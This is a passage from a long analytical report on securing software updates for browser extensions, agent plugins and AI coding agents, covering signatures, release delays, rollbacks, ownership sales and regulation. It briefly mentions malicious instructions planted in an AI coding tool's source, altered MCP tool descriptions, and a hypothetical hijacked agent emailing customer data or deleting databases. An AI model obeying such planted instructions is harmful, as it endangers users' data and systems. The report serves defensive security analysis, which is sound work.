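If a build is reproducible, anyone who runs it on the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then check a release by building it again and comparing hashes, without trusting the publisher's build system. An attacker who compromised that system would have to compromise the outsider's tools in the same way to avoid detection.

Rebuilding a package from source to get the same hash takes some work, because build tools often insert the date, a folder name or a random number, and any of these changes the hash. Outsiders can't do it at all if the source code is private. A text-only skill needs no build, so users can compare it directly with the published copy.

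Rebuilding The Great Suspender from its public code could have exposed the malicious version on the first day, because the released version didn't match that code. A rebuild would not have helped with Amazon Q, because the malicious instruction was in the public source.

### The tools against five attacks

The table assumes that someone actually performs each check, and that a marketplace doesn't hold the publisher's keys.

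| Tool | Stolen upload token | Compromised build system | Tampering by a marketplace | Sale to a malicious buyer | Remote instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to a hash | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version | Detects it | Keeps the old version | No help |
| Publisher's signature | Blocks it if the thief lacks the signing key | No help | Blocks it | No help | No help |
| 2-of-3 signatures | Blocks it | No help unless the signers check the build | Blocks it | No help | No help |
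| Build provenance | Blocks it if the installer requires the right source | Little help, since the records may be false | Detects it | No help | No help |
| Public log | Reveals the release | Records the release | Reveals the different copy | Records the release but not the sale | No help |
| Reproducible build | Detects code missing from the source | Detects it | Detects it | Detects only code missing from the source | No help |

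Tampering by a marketplace is the easiest attack to detect, because the altered file can be compared with the genuine one. If someone steals a token or buys the software and then releases a malicious version, a pin protects the user only until they move it to that version. Leaving the pin in place also blocks security fixes.

Signatures, pins and provenance records don't help with remote instructions because they check the package, which doesn't change when the instructions do. Signatures could cover the instructions too. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, would add signatures to the tool descriptions that MCP servers send to agents, so that an agent could detect a description altered in transit. But a server's owner could still sign a malicious description.

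### Why a sale passes every check

If Ana, Ben and Chloe sell their plugin, the buyer gets the repository, the publisher account and all three keys. The buyer can then add a few lines that steal passwords and release a new version in the usual way.

The file's hash matches the one in the release list. The list has two valid signatures. It would also have them if the sellers had used a new root file to hand over to the buyer's keys, which the framework is designed to allow. The provenance record correctly names the same repository and workflow. The log shows that everyone got the same version, and an outsider who rebuilds it gets an identical file. All of these results are correct because the buyer is now the publisher.

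The fix for the npm flaw might not reveal a sale either, because a repository can keep its permanent ID when its owner transfers it to someone else.

A log tied to the owner's identity could add the missing record of which person or company is responsible for each program, along with the date of every transfer and signatures from both sides. An updater could then pause after a change of owner until the user agrees to continue. Researchers could also count how many sold programs later became malicious. The log could have recorded the extension sales that LayerX dated, because those sales involved a change in the owner shown by the store.

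The log would still miss a quiet handover of the login, or the sale of an entire company, since its legal name might stay the same. A buyer could also register a company with no history, as the buyer of QuickLens seems to have done. Identity checks would make this harder but also burden honest developers who prefer to stay anonymous. I think the log would be worth having anyway, mainly because sellers with nothing to hide would probably use it.

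### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

The makers of several coding agents had a chance to standardise some of these checks in 2026, when they released a common package format for skills and tool servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes the format, which lets developers make one plugin that works in several agents. Amazon's cloud division, Cursor's maker Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and GitHub published it on 6 August, and Google joined the same day.

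The Agent Plugins specification requires each package to include a manifest, which needs only the plugin's name and the version of the format. The plugin's own version number is optional. The specification recommends a standard numbering scheme, but agents must not reject a plugin just because its version number doesn't follow it.

The specification has no rule on hashes or signatures, and none of the ten fields it allows in the main part of the manifest is for either. If a developer adds a signature field there, agents must report it as unknown and ignore it. An agent's maker can define its own signature field in a separate area, but other agents may ignore it.

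The Agent Plugins format deliberately leaves publisher identity, provenance and signatures to each agent, along with installation and updates, as Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend this as "the right call" because a code editor and a centrally managed company system have different obligations to their users. They list trust and provenance checks as possible future work. Forkast calls the omission a significant gap, and notes that Anthropic did not take part and that Claude Code was not among the first agents to support the format.

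Hou and colleagues have a good argument for leaving approval prompts and company policy to each agent, but it is weaker for signatures. A shared signature format could still let each agent decide which keys to trust. Without one, a developer may have to sign the same plugin separately for every agent, and many won't. The shared plugin format also makes signature checks more necessary, because a single malicious update can now work in several agents.

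GitHub lets companies block individual plugins or restrict installation to marketplaces they manage. These settings control where a plugin comes from, but they don't show whether anyone has reviewed its latest version.

One rule in the specification could also make recovery harder. Each plugin that runs a program on the user's computer gets a data folder, and the agent must preserve its contents when the plugin updates. The specification suggests storing installed libraries there, among other things. A malicious version could leave an altered library in the folder, and a later clean version might run it. The clean package would still match its hash and signature, because neither covers the data folder.

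## Delaying, staging and reversing updates

A correctly signed release can still be malicious, but other people often discover this within hours of publication. With a release delay, which developers often call a cooldown, a computer installs a new version only after it has been public for a set time. If the publisher or the store withdraws a malicious version during that time, the computer never runs it.

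### Current delays and their defaults

Package managers added release delays in quick succession. Simon Willison, a software developer, writes that pnpm and Yarn added them in September 2025, and Bun, Deno, uv, pip and npm had followed by February 2026. Ruby's Bundler added one in June, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). These tools matter for AI agents because people often install agents and their tool servers from the registries these package managers use.

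| Software | What waits | Default delay |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Automatic extension updates | 2 hours, except for trusted publishers |
| Cursor | Extension installations and updates | None |
| pnpm 11 and later | Packages | 1 day, unless no older version fits |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | Packages | 1 day |
| npm 11.10 and later | Packages | None |
| Claude Code | The program itself | None; the optional "stable" channel is about a week behind |
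| WordPress.org | Plugin updates | 6 hours, for every site |

The Yarn and npm defaults come from JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives pnpm's default delay as one day, but *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that pnpm installs a younger version if no version old enough satisfies the request. In recent releases, this exception does not apply if the user sets the delay explicitly.

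VS Code introduced its delay on extension updates in June 2026. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that the delay exempts trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, and calls this strange because their accounts are the most valuable to hijack. I agree, especially since the malicious Amazon Q release came from a large, well-known company. Two weeks later Microsoft let users change the length of the delay, according to Neowin's *Microsoft updates Visual Studio Code with easier language model discovery*.

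In Cursor, individuals can set their own delay for extension updates, and team administrators can enforce one that developers can't shorten, according to Cursor's *Extensions*. Many people may not know about the feature. In July 2026 jsimecek requested it in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)* and learned that it already existed.

### What a delay saves and what it costs

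A delay also holds back security fixes. A simple formula for the expected yearly loss with a delay of *d* hours shows the trade-off:

L(d) = M·H·P(T > d) + V·r·d·K

- *M* is the number of malicious releases a year among the programs someone uses.
- *H* is the harm if one of them gets installed.
- *T* is the time until someone withdraws a malicious release, so P(T > d) is the chance that it is still available when the delay ends.
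- *V* is the number of security fixes a year.
- *r* is the hourly chance that an attacker exploits a flaw the user hasn't yet patched.
- *K* is the harm from such an attack.

The formula assumes that the user installs every malicious release that outlasts the delay. It also assumes that the delay postpones every fix by exactly *d* hours, that an attack is equally likely in each of those hours, and that *r·d* is small. It further assumes that malicious releases are discovered equally fast no matter how many people delay their updates.

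Suppose a company expects one malicious release every two years (M = 0.5), each causing $200,000 of harm. It gets 40 security fixes a year, and an attack on an unpatched flaw would cost $100,000. The hourly chance of such an attack is 0.001%. These values are invented.

We can use real attacks to estimate the chance that a malicious release is withdrawn before a delay ends. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of npm and PyPI packages. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time, so the 30-day row below assumes that it was still available.

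| Delay | Loss from malicious releases | Loss from late fixes | Total | Total if *r* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 day | $12,200 | $960 | $13,160 | $21,800 |
| 7 days | $2,440 | $6,720 | $9,160 | $69,640 |
| 30 days | $2,440 | $28,800 | $31,240 | $290,440 |

Each extra hour of delay costs this company $40 because fixes arrive late. Going from one day to seven prevents an average of $68 in losses from malicious releases for each hour added, so the longer delay is worthwhile. If attacks on unpatched flaws are ten times as likely, each extra hour costs $400, and one day is the best of the four choices and still far better than no delay.

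The right delay therefore depends heavily on *r*, which few companies know. Tassio (2026) studied how long malicious npm packages took to detect and recommended a delay of eight days, with "little to no negative impact on developers". The detection times support the choice of eight days, but they can't be used to measure the harm from late fixes.

A delay also adds to any existing lag. *YUL* (2026) points out that update bots run on a schedule and notice an outdated library only after a developer has saved it to the shared project. For an organisation that takes 43 days to patch a flaw, the median in Verizon's data, one more day makes little difference. A delay matters mainly for people who would otherwise have installed the fix within hours, including most people with automatic updates.

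### Delays tested on past attacks

The shortest well-documented exposure involved Nx Console, a VS Code extension with 2.2 million installs. On 18 May 2026, attackers used a contributor's stolen token to publish a malicious version. According to Silva's *The Wild West of VS Code extensions*, it was available for 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 minutes on Open VSX.

A GitHub employee's computer automatically installed the Nx Console update during the 18-minute window, and the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Silva explains that VS Code checks for updates every 12 hours but also installs updates it finds in other ways, such as when someone searches the marketplace. The two-hour delay that Microsoft introduced 16 days later would have stopped this automatic update, unless Nx Console's publisher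 was on the exempt list.

Two hours would not have been enough for the longer attacks.

| Malicious release | Time available | 2-hour delay | 24-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console | 18 and 36 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Too short | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Claude Code extension, from Cursor | About 11 hours | Too short | Avoids it, if the clock starts with the altered copy | Avoids it, on the same condition |
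| Cyberhaven | About 25 hours | Too short | Too short, but only just | Avoids it |
| postmark-mcp | About a week | Too short | Too short | Too short |

Of the three attacks that lasted between 8 and 25 hours, a 24-hour delay would have avoided two and a 48-hour delay all three. Cyberhaven removed the compromised package roughly 23 hours and 20 minutes after the code became active, so a 24-hour delay might have worked with about 40 minutes to spare, which is too small a margin to rely on. The test is also hypothetical, because Chrome gives private users no ordinary way to hold back an update.

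The Cursor result depends on when the delay starts. Cursor's delay starts when a version is published on the marketplace, but the attacker put altered copies of the extension directly on the marketplace's cache. If the delay had started when Anthropic published the genuine version with the same number, it might already have run out. Starting the delay when a file with a new hash first appears would close this gap.

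Such tests are most likely to include attacks that people discovered quickly. The 41 releases that Santos-Grueiro studied were online for a median of 3.1 hours, but the sample couldn't include attacks that nobody had found yet. No practical delay helps against a publisher who can stay undetected for months. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and went undetected from March 2021 to November 2024. The buyer of about 30 WordPress plugins waited eight months before activating a backdoor.

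Socket reports that critics argue a sophisticated attacker can wait out the delay. For example, malicious code could check the date and do nothing for its first ten days. This would defeat an eight-day delay if people find the code only through the damage it does, but not if someone reads the code during those eight days.

### Whether anyone finds an attack if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait before installing a new release rely on others to install it first and suffer the consequences. It argues that if everyone waited a week, an attack would be discovered a week later.

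William Woodruff, who made an influential case for delays in November 2025, accepts part of this. In carlana's discussion thread on the essay, Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying mostly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He cited the attacks on two software packages, Trivy and LiteLLM. Scanning companies found both attacks without relying on the victims to discover them.

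Measurements suggest that scanners can find malware before any user is harmed. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), researchers ran a scanner on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main registry of Python code, over 37 days. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms, few enough for a person to check each one.

Registries also run their own scans. OpenSourceMalware quotes a GitHub engineer who wrote in April 2026 that npm scans every package version and that people review the detections before npm acts. In July, npm moved this scan to before publication. Microsoft (2025) scans VS Code extensions on upload and again shortly after publication. It also runs them in a sandbox to watch what they do.

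These scans miss some malware, though. Microsoft's scan did not flag the malicious version of Nx Console. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) examined 8,249 new PyPI packages from a three-month period and found 233 malicious ones, 219 of which were missing from two widely used databases of malicious packages. This is good evidence that a new scanner can find malware without anyone first falling victim to it, but also that existing scanners had missed most of it. A few altered lines in a large, familiar program may be harder to recognise than a malicious new package.

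Publishers can also notice an attack. The Nx maintainer received an automatic email about the malicious upload six minutes after it happened, and the version was removed 11 minutes later. After a sale, such an email would go to the buyer.

I think Woodruff's reply is mostly right, at least for code that a scanner can recognise. But some attacks are discovered through their victims, as the Trust Wallet thefts seem to have been. If everyone waited, these attacks would last longer, and the formula would overstate the benefit of waiting. A store that holds each release while it checks the code, as WordPress does, removes the need for some users to install it before others, but users then depend on how well the store checks.

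### Urgent fixes

Most security fixes can wait a day, but a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting usually can't. Letting urgent fixes skip the delay can greatly reduce losses. For the company above, with the higher value of *r*, if four of the 40 fixes account for 90% of the risk and those four skip a seven-day delay, the total loss falls from $69,640 to $9,160.

An attacker can abuse this exception by calling a malicious release urgent. Someone who has stolen a publisher account can usually write the release notes too, and would be likely to call the release a "critical security fix". In the same example, each percentage point of malicious releases that get through as urgent adds about $980 to the expected loss. If more than about 13% get through this way, a plain one-day delay would be better than a seven-day delay with this exception.

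A company shouldn't rely only on a publisher's claim that a release fixes a security flaw. It could also require a matching entry in a public database of flaws and have a person read the changes. This is harder to fake than a release note, though an attacker could still hide malicious code in a release that also fixes a real flaw.

Exceptions should also be narrow. Socket suggests temporarily setting the delay to zero when an urgent patch has to ship, but that would let in every other new package. Santos-Grueiro recommends naming the exact version in the exception. He studied exceptions to a different pnpm check, which refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one, but the same reasoning applies to delays. After that check blocked a legitimate version of axios, a popular JavaScript library, anyone who exempted the whole package would also have let in the attacker's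 version that followed.

Real fixes can also look suspicious. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a library with about a billion downloads a week, published a security fix for an older version by hand instead of through the project's usual automated process. pnpm's check now treats that fix as a possible takeover.

A company can also push people to install an urgent fix. Anthropic lets administrators set a minimum version of Claude Code, and older versions won't start.

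### Staged rollouts and slower channels

A staged rollout sends a new version to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. One proposal that InfoQ describes would send VS Code extension updates to 5% of users immediately, to another 10% a couple of hours later, and to the rest over several days.

For an extension with 100,000 users who update automatically, a malicious version withdrawn within two hours would reach at most 5,000 of them. One withdrawn after eight hours would reach at most 15,000, if the rollout stayed at 15% for the rest of the day. Staging the rollout partly answers the free-rider objection, because some users always receive the update before others. But it doesn't protect those first users, and 5% of Nx Console's 2.2 million installs is 110,000.

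Chrome lets the publisher choose what percentage of users receive an update, so someone who steals the publisher's account can set it to 100%. The store would have to enforce the stages itself for them to limit the damage from a hijacked account.

Separate channels let users choose how early they get new versions. Claude Code's stable channel lags by about a week, which is longer than the exposure windows of Cline, Cursor and Cyberhaven. But Anthropic decides what goes into the channel, so the lag might not protect users from an attacker who took over Anthropic's release system. A delay that the user's computer enforces doesn't have this weakness. A new model can also require a newer version of Claude Code than the stable channel offers, which gives users who want the model immediately a reason to leave the channel.

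### Allowlists

An allowlist is a list of the only programs or publishers an organisation permits. It lowers *M* in the formula by reducing the number of update channels an attacker could use. According to *How to lock down / allowlist extensions for Cursor*, Cursor supports allowlists for extensions, and a company can prevent developers from bypassing one by enforcing it through its device management system. Agent plugins have a separate list, as *Controlling Plugins* explains, so a company that sets up only one list leaves the other kind of add-on unrestricted.

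An allowlist may not stop a malicious update to an approved program. Nx Console had millions of installs and a verified badge, so many companies would have approved it. VS Code's allowlist can specify versions as well as publishers. This gives much stronger protection, but someone has to approve each update.

### Rolling back and disabling remotely

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. If a store offers the old version again, computers that already have the bad one may keep it, because many updaters install only versions with a higher number.

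Attackers published a malicious version 1.0.1 of an extension from AsyncAPI, a software project, on the Open VSX registry. On 26 November 2025 the registry removed it and went back to version 1.0.0, which left editors that already had 1.0.1 still running it. According to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, between 100 and 200 new repositories of stolen data appeared every day for the next month, and more than 90% of infections in that period came from the extension. On 24 December AsyncAPI published a clean version 1.1.0, which editors installed automatically. Within five days the number of new repositories had fallen to a handful a day.

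Automatic updates, which had helped the malicious version spread, also removed it. Publishers should therefore release the clean code under a higher version number, as Trust Wallet did. A release delay, however, also holds back the clean version. Someone who had installed Cline 2.3.0 by hand and had a two-day delay on updates would have had to make an exception for 2.4.0.

Some stores can also disable a program remotely. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, the editor automatically uninstalls any extension on Microsoft's block list. Microsoft was already blocking extensions in 2018, when Maetzel's *Event-Stream Package Security Update* listed some it had blocked because of a malicious library. Silva writes that marketplaces have "no kill-switch" for installed extensions, but he may have been thinking of versions that a store only withdraws, and his main example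 comes from Open VSX, a different store. Removal doesn't delete copies that a company has saved on its own servers, and such copies caused about 5% of the later infections that Wiz studied.

Claude Code lets administrators set a maximum version as well as a minimum, so they can keep a newer version with a known problem from starting. But a malicious version could presumably omit this check, just as it could omit the agent's own sandbox.

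### What a clean version cannot undo

Installing a clean version doesn't cancel stolen credentials. When Wiz checked in late December 2025, about a month after the main attack, the owners or platforms had cancelled more than 95% of the stolen GitHub tokens but only about half of the cloud credentials. More than 200 stolen keys for AI services still worked. One leaked key had already led to the thefts at Trust Wallet.

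Programs that a malicious version installed can also remain after that version is removed. Besides offering its clean-up scripts, Cursor told people with the altered Claude Code extension to consider rebuilding the whole computer and to change their passwords from a different, trusted computer. Changing them on the affected computer could give the attacker the new passwords.

An AI agent that follows malicious instructions might email a customer list to a stranger, delete a database that has no backup, or add code to a shared project that colleagues then install. Repairing the damage requires knowing what the agent did. The malicious version could have altered a log on the same computer, so the records kept by the email provider, the cloud service or the code host are usually a better place to start.

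## Store rules and law on updates and changes of owner

Signatures don't reveal a sale, because the buyer gets the seller's keys. Stores and governments could make up for this with rules about sales, such as requiring notice to users or a review of the new owner's first release. The main extension stores have few such rules, and the closest laws deal with security flaws, personal data or national security.

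### Three kinds of transfer

In the simplest kind of ownership change, a publisher sells one program and moves it to the buyer's account. The store can see this because the move happens in its own systems. WordPress.org, for example, logs each change of a plugin's owner and each new person who gets release rights, as Mika Epstein of its plugin review team explained in *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*. Epstein was replying to ianatkins, who had asked for those changes to be public.

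If someone buys the whole company instead, the accounts and keys can stay the same. Epstein, who handled transfers, said that in this case "there's nothing we could track", and guessed that public notices would cover "MAYBE half" of all changes of owner. ianatkins suggested watching for a new website or email domain, which would catch some company sales but not those where the buyer keeps the brand.

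The third kind is a handover by a volunteer maintainer, often without payment. The store's records may show a new owner, or only one more person with release rights. WordPress's *Take Over an Existing Plugin* tells the new maintainer to review all the code and document the change of ownership in the plugin's readme. This is sensible advice for an honest maintainer, but it relies on the new maintainer to do the review, and that person may be the security risk.

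A seller can also hand over a Chrome extension without transferring it to another publisher. Under Google's *Share ownership*, a publisher can have several members, and an Admin can add or remove others. The seller could presumably make the buyer an Admin and then leave. Google could see the change of members, but it would look much like a company replacing an employee.

### What the stores require

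The table covers transfers from one account to another, the kind that stores can see most easily.

| Store | How the transfer works | Required notice to existing users | Code review because of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | The publisher asks Google through a support form | None in the store policies | None in the store policies |
| Edge | The owner emails Microsoft with a reason, and both sides confirm | None in the transfer rules | None in the transfer rules |
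| Firefox | The owner does it alone | None in the add-on policies | None in the add-on policies |
| WordPress, under 10,000 users | The owner does it alone | None in the transfer rules | None in the transfer rules |
| WordPress, larger or featured plugins | The owner emails the plugin team with a reason | None in the transfer rules | None in the transfer rules; the team can delay or refuse the transfer |

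All of these stores still apply their ordinary review to later updates. Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on* describes automated checks before a Firefox add-on is signed and possible manual review at any time. WordPress holds and scans every release, whoever owns the plugin.

When a store does check a transfer, it mostly checks the seller. WordPress's *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* requires the request to be emailed from the current owner's address, and says that the team processes most requests without issue. This makes it harder for a thief to move a stolen plugin to another account, but does little to stop a genuine owner from selling to a criminal.

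Microsoft takes about three weeks to process the transfer of an Edge extension. The old owner's name then stays on the store page until the new owner publishes an update, so users first see a sign of the sale when they get the new owner's first code. Microsoft could fix this by changing the name when it completes the transfer.

Google's *Program Policies* for Chrome allow a developer to pass user data to a buyer only with the user's explicit prior consent, and Microsoft requires such consent for Edge before any sale that may involve a transfer of user data. But a buyer who wants passwords can collect them with the next update, without the seller's records, and many extensions have no stored data to hand over.

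Google has also tightened its general rules on data. Since 1 August 2026, developers must tell users if their data practices change after installation (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). For Firefox, Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* require users to opt in before an add-on sends personal data or adds features unrelated to its main purpose. These rules should restrain a new owner who wants to add tracking and stay in the store. A thief will ignore them, but breaking them gives the store a clear reason to remove the extension.

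In *Add-on ownership changes need to be indicated to reviewers / admins*, a Mozilla bug report opened 14 years ago, jorgev wrote that some add-ons had changed hands and then received "radical updates" that could harm users. Jorgev asked for a way to pay special attention to these add-ons' later releases, and Mozilla marked the request as fixed in 2015. Any store that logs transfers could add a flag of this kind, and it would not burden honest developers.

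Agent plugins often change owners outside the marketplace that lists them. Many are hosted in GitHub repositories. When an owner transfers a repository, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so the marketplace entry can keep working without being edited. If a marketplace pins plugins to exact commits, as Anthropic's community marketplace does, its maintainers can check for a new owner each time they change the pinned commit. They don't get this opportunity when an entry follows a branch.

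### Telling users about a new owner

ianatkins proposed that the first release under a new owner should show a notice in the site's administration area, with a link to the new privacy policy, and that the plugin's page should mention the change. The plugin behind the request, Members, had not become malicious. It had begun to promote its new owner's paid products, and ianatkins had struggled to work out whether the developer was still the same person. Its original developer, who had announced the sale on company blogs, supported the idea of better notices.

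The store would have to notify users of a change of owner, because a malicious buyer would leave the notice out of the plugin. The notice should also arrive before the new owner's first update, so that people can uninstall the plugin while they still have the version they chose.

Few users would probably act on a notice that a program has changed owner. Suppose a store detects half of all changes of owner and one user in five removes a program after a notice. Notices would then protect about 10% of the users of programs that turn malicious. The one-in-five figure is invented, and even that may be too high for people with hundreds of plugins. A public list of transfers might help more, since researchers could compare the new owner's first release with the previous owner's last one.

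If moving a program to a new account triggers a notice to users, a malicious buyer also has a reason to ask for the seller's login instead. WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?* argued that covering half of the changes "would be better than none". I agree, as long as users don't take the absence of a notice as proof that the owner hasn't changed.

### Asking for consent again

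A store could go further and disable a sold extension until each user accepts the new owner, as Chrome does when an update triggers a new permission warning. To interrupt fewer users, the store could limit the rule to extensions with broad permissions, such as reading every web page.

This would have interrupted purchases like Tuckner's, in which the buyer needed no new permission. It would also protect people who have forgotten they have the extension, because the extension would stay off if they never answered. Google already forbids requesting permissions for features that don't exist yet, but publishers would have a more immediate reason to request fewer permissions if requesting too many made their extensions harder to sell.

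The rule would make buying an extension less profitable for both honest and dishonest buyers, but it wouldn't necessarily help honest buyers outbid dishonest ones. In the earlier example of an extension with 50,000 users, an honest buyer expected to make $18,000 in a year and a thief $25,000. If half the users refuse the new owner or ignore the prompt, those sums fall to $9,000 and $12,500, and the thief can still bid more.

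This rule also has drawbacks for users. Someone whose ad blocker or password manager suddenly stops working may click "accept" without reading anything, or carry on without the protection. I would apply the rule only to extensions that can read or change every page, and show the prompt only once per sale.

### A 30-day wait

A store could forbid a new owner from releasing any update for 30 days after a transfer. The table shows how this rule would apply to three of the extension sales with known dates and one WordPress sale.

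| Program | Days from change of owner to malicious version | Effect of a 30-day freeze |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoExpress Editor | 11 | Postpones it by 19 days |
| QuickLens | 16 | Postpones it by 14 days |
| Extension Canva for Chrome | 35 | None |
| Essential Plugin's WordPress plugins | 88 | None |

The last figure, from a timeline by anchor.host, is measured from the day the buyer's new WordPress account appeared. A 30-day rule would hardly have hindered this buyer, who had paid six figures for the business and then left the backdoor unused for months.

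Even in the first two cases, the freeze only delays the attack. If the malicious version then stays available for just as long as it would have without the freeze, the same number of people may run it. The delay helps only if something happens in the meantime, such as users uninstalling the extension after a notice or the store investigating the buyer.

Freezing updates after a program changes owner also delays genuine fixes. If a program gets four security fixes a year at random times, a 30-day freeze will delay about one fix for every three sales, by 15 days on average. A store could let the seller keep releasing urgent fixes during the freeze, but many sellers are leaving because they no longer want to do that work.

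I think stores should review a new owner's first release more closely, whenever it comes, rather than impose a fixed wait. In the Essential Plugin case, the new account's first commit planted the backdoor, and the changelog described it as a compatibility check. Reviewers of that release would have had the malicious code in front of them on day 88, although they might still have missed the backdoor. Buyers would soon learn to release something harmless first, so the store would have to extend the closer review to, say, the first five releases and any later one that changes how the program contacts outside servers.

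### Taking away badges

As of September 2024, a Chrome extension kept its Featured badge, ID and creation date when it was transferred to another developer account. Patrick Kettner of the Chrome team confirmed this in reply to CB (2024), in *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*. A buyer therefore got a listing that looked as old and as well regarded as before the sale.

Removing the badge automatically would take little effort and would lower the price of an extension sold partly for its badge. But a badge mainly influences people deciding whether to install something, and a malicious update reaches existing users first.

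Losing a badge can also hurt honest developers. In April 2026 several lost theirs after routine updates, so a user who saw the badge disappear and suspected a sale would have been wrong. Alyssa (2026), in *Long-standing featured extension lost badge after routine update*, wrote that the loss mattered a lot because the extension was her business. Google's Oliver Dunk later said in *Lost featured badge following recent update* (2026) that the problem should be resolved.

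Google's decision to end the badge makes the proposal mostly irrelevant for Chrome, but it still applies to other privileges that a store grants because of someone's record. VS Code, for instance, exempts trusted publishers from its two-hour update delay. An exemption based on the old owner's record should end when that owner leaves.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It puts the main duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Under the adopted text, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most others begin on 11 December 2027.

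Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws without delay throughout a product's support period, which is normally at least five years. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone them. These options permit the release delays that many developers now use. Manufacturers must also deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. After a sale, a user could then accept the fixes while holding back the new owner's other changes.

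The reporting duties cover flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. One example of a severe incident in the regulation's preamble is an attacker putting malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. After learning of either, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report on an incident is due within a month of that notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

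A hijack like Cyberhaven's would clearly fit this description today. The altered Claude Code extension of October 2026 is a harder case, because Anthropic made the product but the attacker altered it in Cursor's marketplace. The reports go to the authorities and are not automatically public, so the lack of a published report doesn't indicate whether a company complied.

The Act as adopted doesn't require anyone to report a change of owner. A manufacturer must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users if it is closing down and can no longer meet its duties, but users may face a greater risk from a malicious buyer than from a program that nobody updates. The buyer takes over the manufacturer's duties, but a buyer who is planning an attack won't report it.

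In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point where companies would send incident reports under several EU laws. The proposal does not address product ownership.

The Act also leaves out many of the programs in this field, including free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and most services that run only on a website. A hobbyist's extension could therefore come under the Act after a sale, but only because the new owner has started to make money from it.

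### Old promises and new owners

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has dealt with changes of owner through companies' promises about data. In 2014, when Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp, the FTC's head of consumer protection wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still apply after the sale. The company would need users' affirmative consent before using already collected data in ways that broke those promises.

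In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow wider use of people's data, such as training AI on it. This applies whether or not the company has changed owners. An agent provider that had promised not to train on customers' code couldn't safely drop that promise for code it had already collected just by editing its online terms.

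The FTC's position covers what a company does with data and what it tells people. It doesn't require notice of a change of publisher or a check of the next update. It is also easier to enforce against a known American company than against an extension owner who has given a false name.

Governments can stop some sales. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, including purchases of companies with sensitive data on many people. It can also act after a sale. The Chinese company Kunlun finished buying the dating app Grindr in 2018 and sold it in 2020 under pressure from the committee, reportedly because of concerns about users' data.

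Officials use this kind of review to decide whether a foreign owner is a threat to the country. It does not cover domestic buyers, and the parties to a $50 extension sale are unlikely to file it with a national security committee.

### How regulators audit vehicle updates

Carmakers face much closer supervision of their updates. UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing software updates. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's processes, and the certificate lasts at most three years.

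The manufacturer must determine which vehicles each update suits and whether it affects a system that the authorities have approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before release. For updates sent over the air, the manufacturer must tell the owner what the update is for, and the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or reach a safe state if the installation fails.

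The manufacturer must also report any change that affects the basis of its certificate. A sale of the company doesn't automatically count, but it would if the new owner replaced the people or systems that control updates. This requirement addresses the security risk more directly than a rule about shareholders would, and it could also cover such replacements at a company whose owner stays the same.

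The whole system would be far too burdensome for browser extensions, because the developer of a free extension may work alone, while a carmaker has thousands of employees and releases relatively few updates. A company that sells a coding agent to large businesses is more like the carmaker, and its customers could ask for some of the same evidence in their contracts: who can release an update, who checks it, and whether the company will tell them when either changes.

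### Agent companies that changed hands

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming on computers in the cloud. The company had Chinese founders and had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The company told customers that it would keep running its subscription service through its own app and website.

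China's commerce ministry began examining the deal in January 2026, and in April the country's economic planning agency prohibited it and ordered the parties to undo it. No evidence has been published that either company misused the agent or its users' data. But undoing the purchase means control of the agent changes a second time, and users had no more say in the order than in the original sale.

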